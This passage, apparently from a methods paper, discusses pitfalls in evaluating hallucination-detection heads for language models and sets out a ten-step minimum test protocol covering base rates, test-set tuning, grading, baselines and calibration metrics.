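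A score that ranks answers equally well on every subject still has to be interpreted separately for each one, because error rates differ. *HalluScan* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 2.5% for common-sense questions, 74% for open-domain questions and 93% for scientific ones. If a head flagged 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones in all three categories, about 9% of the common-sense answers it flagged would be wrong, compared with 98% of the scientific ones.

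A head can also transfer well by checking facts, as Obeso and colleagues' heads seem to do, without reflecting what the particular model knows. Using the head to score another model's answers helps detect this. *HACK* (2025) found that hallucination detection depends somewhat on the model, as a probe trained on data made for one model detected that model's hallucinations better than a probe trained on general data did.

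### Tuning on the test data

A useless score tested on 100 right and 100 wrong answers has an AUROC of 0.50, give or take about 0.04. The best of 32 independent useless scores, one for each layer, will typically reach about 0.58. In real models, neighboring layers give similar scores, which makes the effect smaller, but choosing a layer, a cutoff or even the direction of a score on the test data still inflates the result.

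Tuning on test data is acceptable when the aim is to find the best result a method could achieve. Paplhám and colleagues did this when they combined each method's two estimates, as they acknowledge. Even with this advantage, the combinations gained little, which makes the finding stronger. A head meant for deployment has to be judged with its settings already fixed.

### A minimum test protocol

The following steps would cover these problems for a new head.

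1. State what the score is for, such as withholding answers or triggering a search, and choose the loss to match.
2. Divide the questions into training, tuning and test sets, keeping paraphrases and questions about the same entity together. Fix the layer, direction and cutoff before opening the test set. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.013.
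3. Grade the answers with several judges and have people check a sample, including long answers and cases where the judges disagree. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) checked 100 outputs by hand and found one grading mistake, which is reassuring but still compatible with an error rate of about 5%.
4. Compare the head with answer length, each subject's average error rate, the highest token probability, entropy, and a linear probe on the final hidden state.
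5. Report the calibration error, the Brier score or log loss, the AUROC, and both the raw and normalized areas under the selective-risk curve.
6. Combine the head with entropy and count the extra errors caught with the same number of flags.
7. Test it on matched clear, many-answer and vague questions. If the head outputs a spread, measure joint log-loss too.
8. Repeat the test on whole subjects left out of training, without changing the cutoff.
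9. Measure ordinary performance before and after adding the head, including accuracy, next-token loss and the share of questions the model declines. If the training changed the backbone, the fair comparison is a model that had the same extra training without the head's loss. Report the computing time as well, split into preparing the inputs, training and running the head, as *OpenHalDet* (2026) does.
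10. Before claiming that training preserved a signal, fit new probes of the same kind to models trained with and without the method, and repeat this over several training runs. If the probes do equally well on both, the signal was there without the method.
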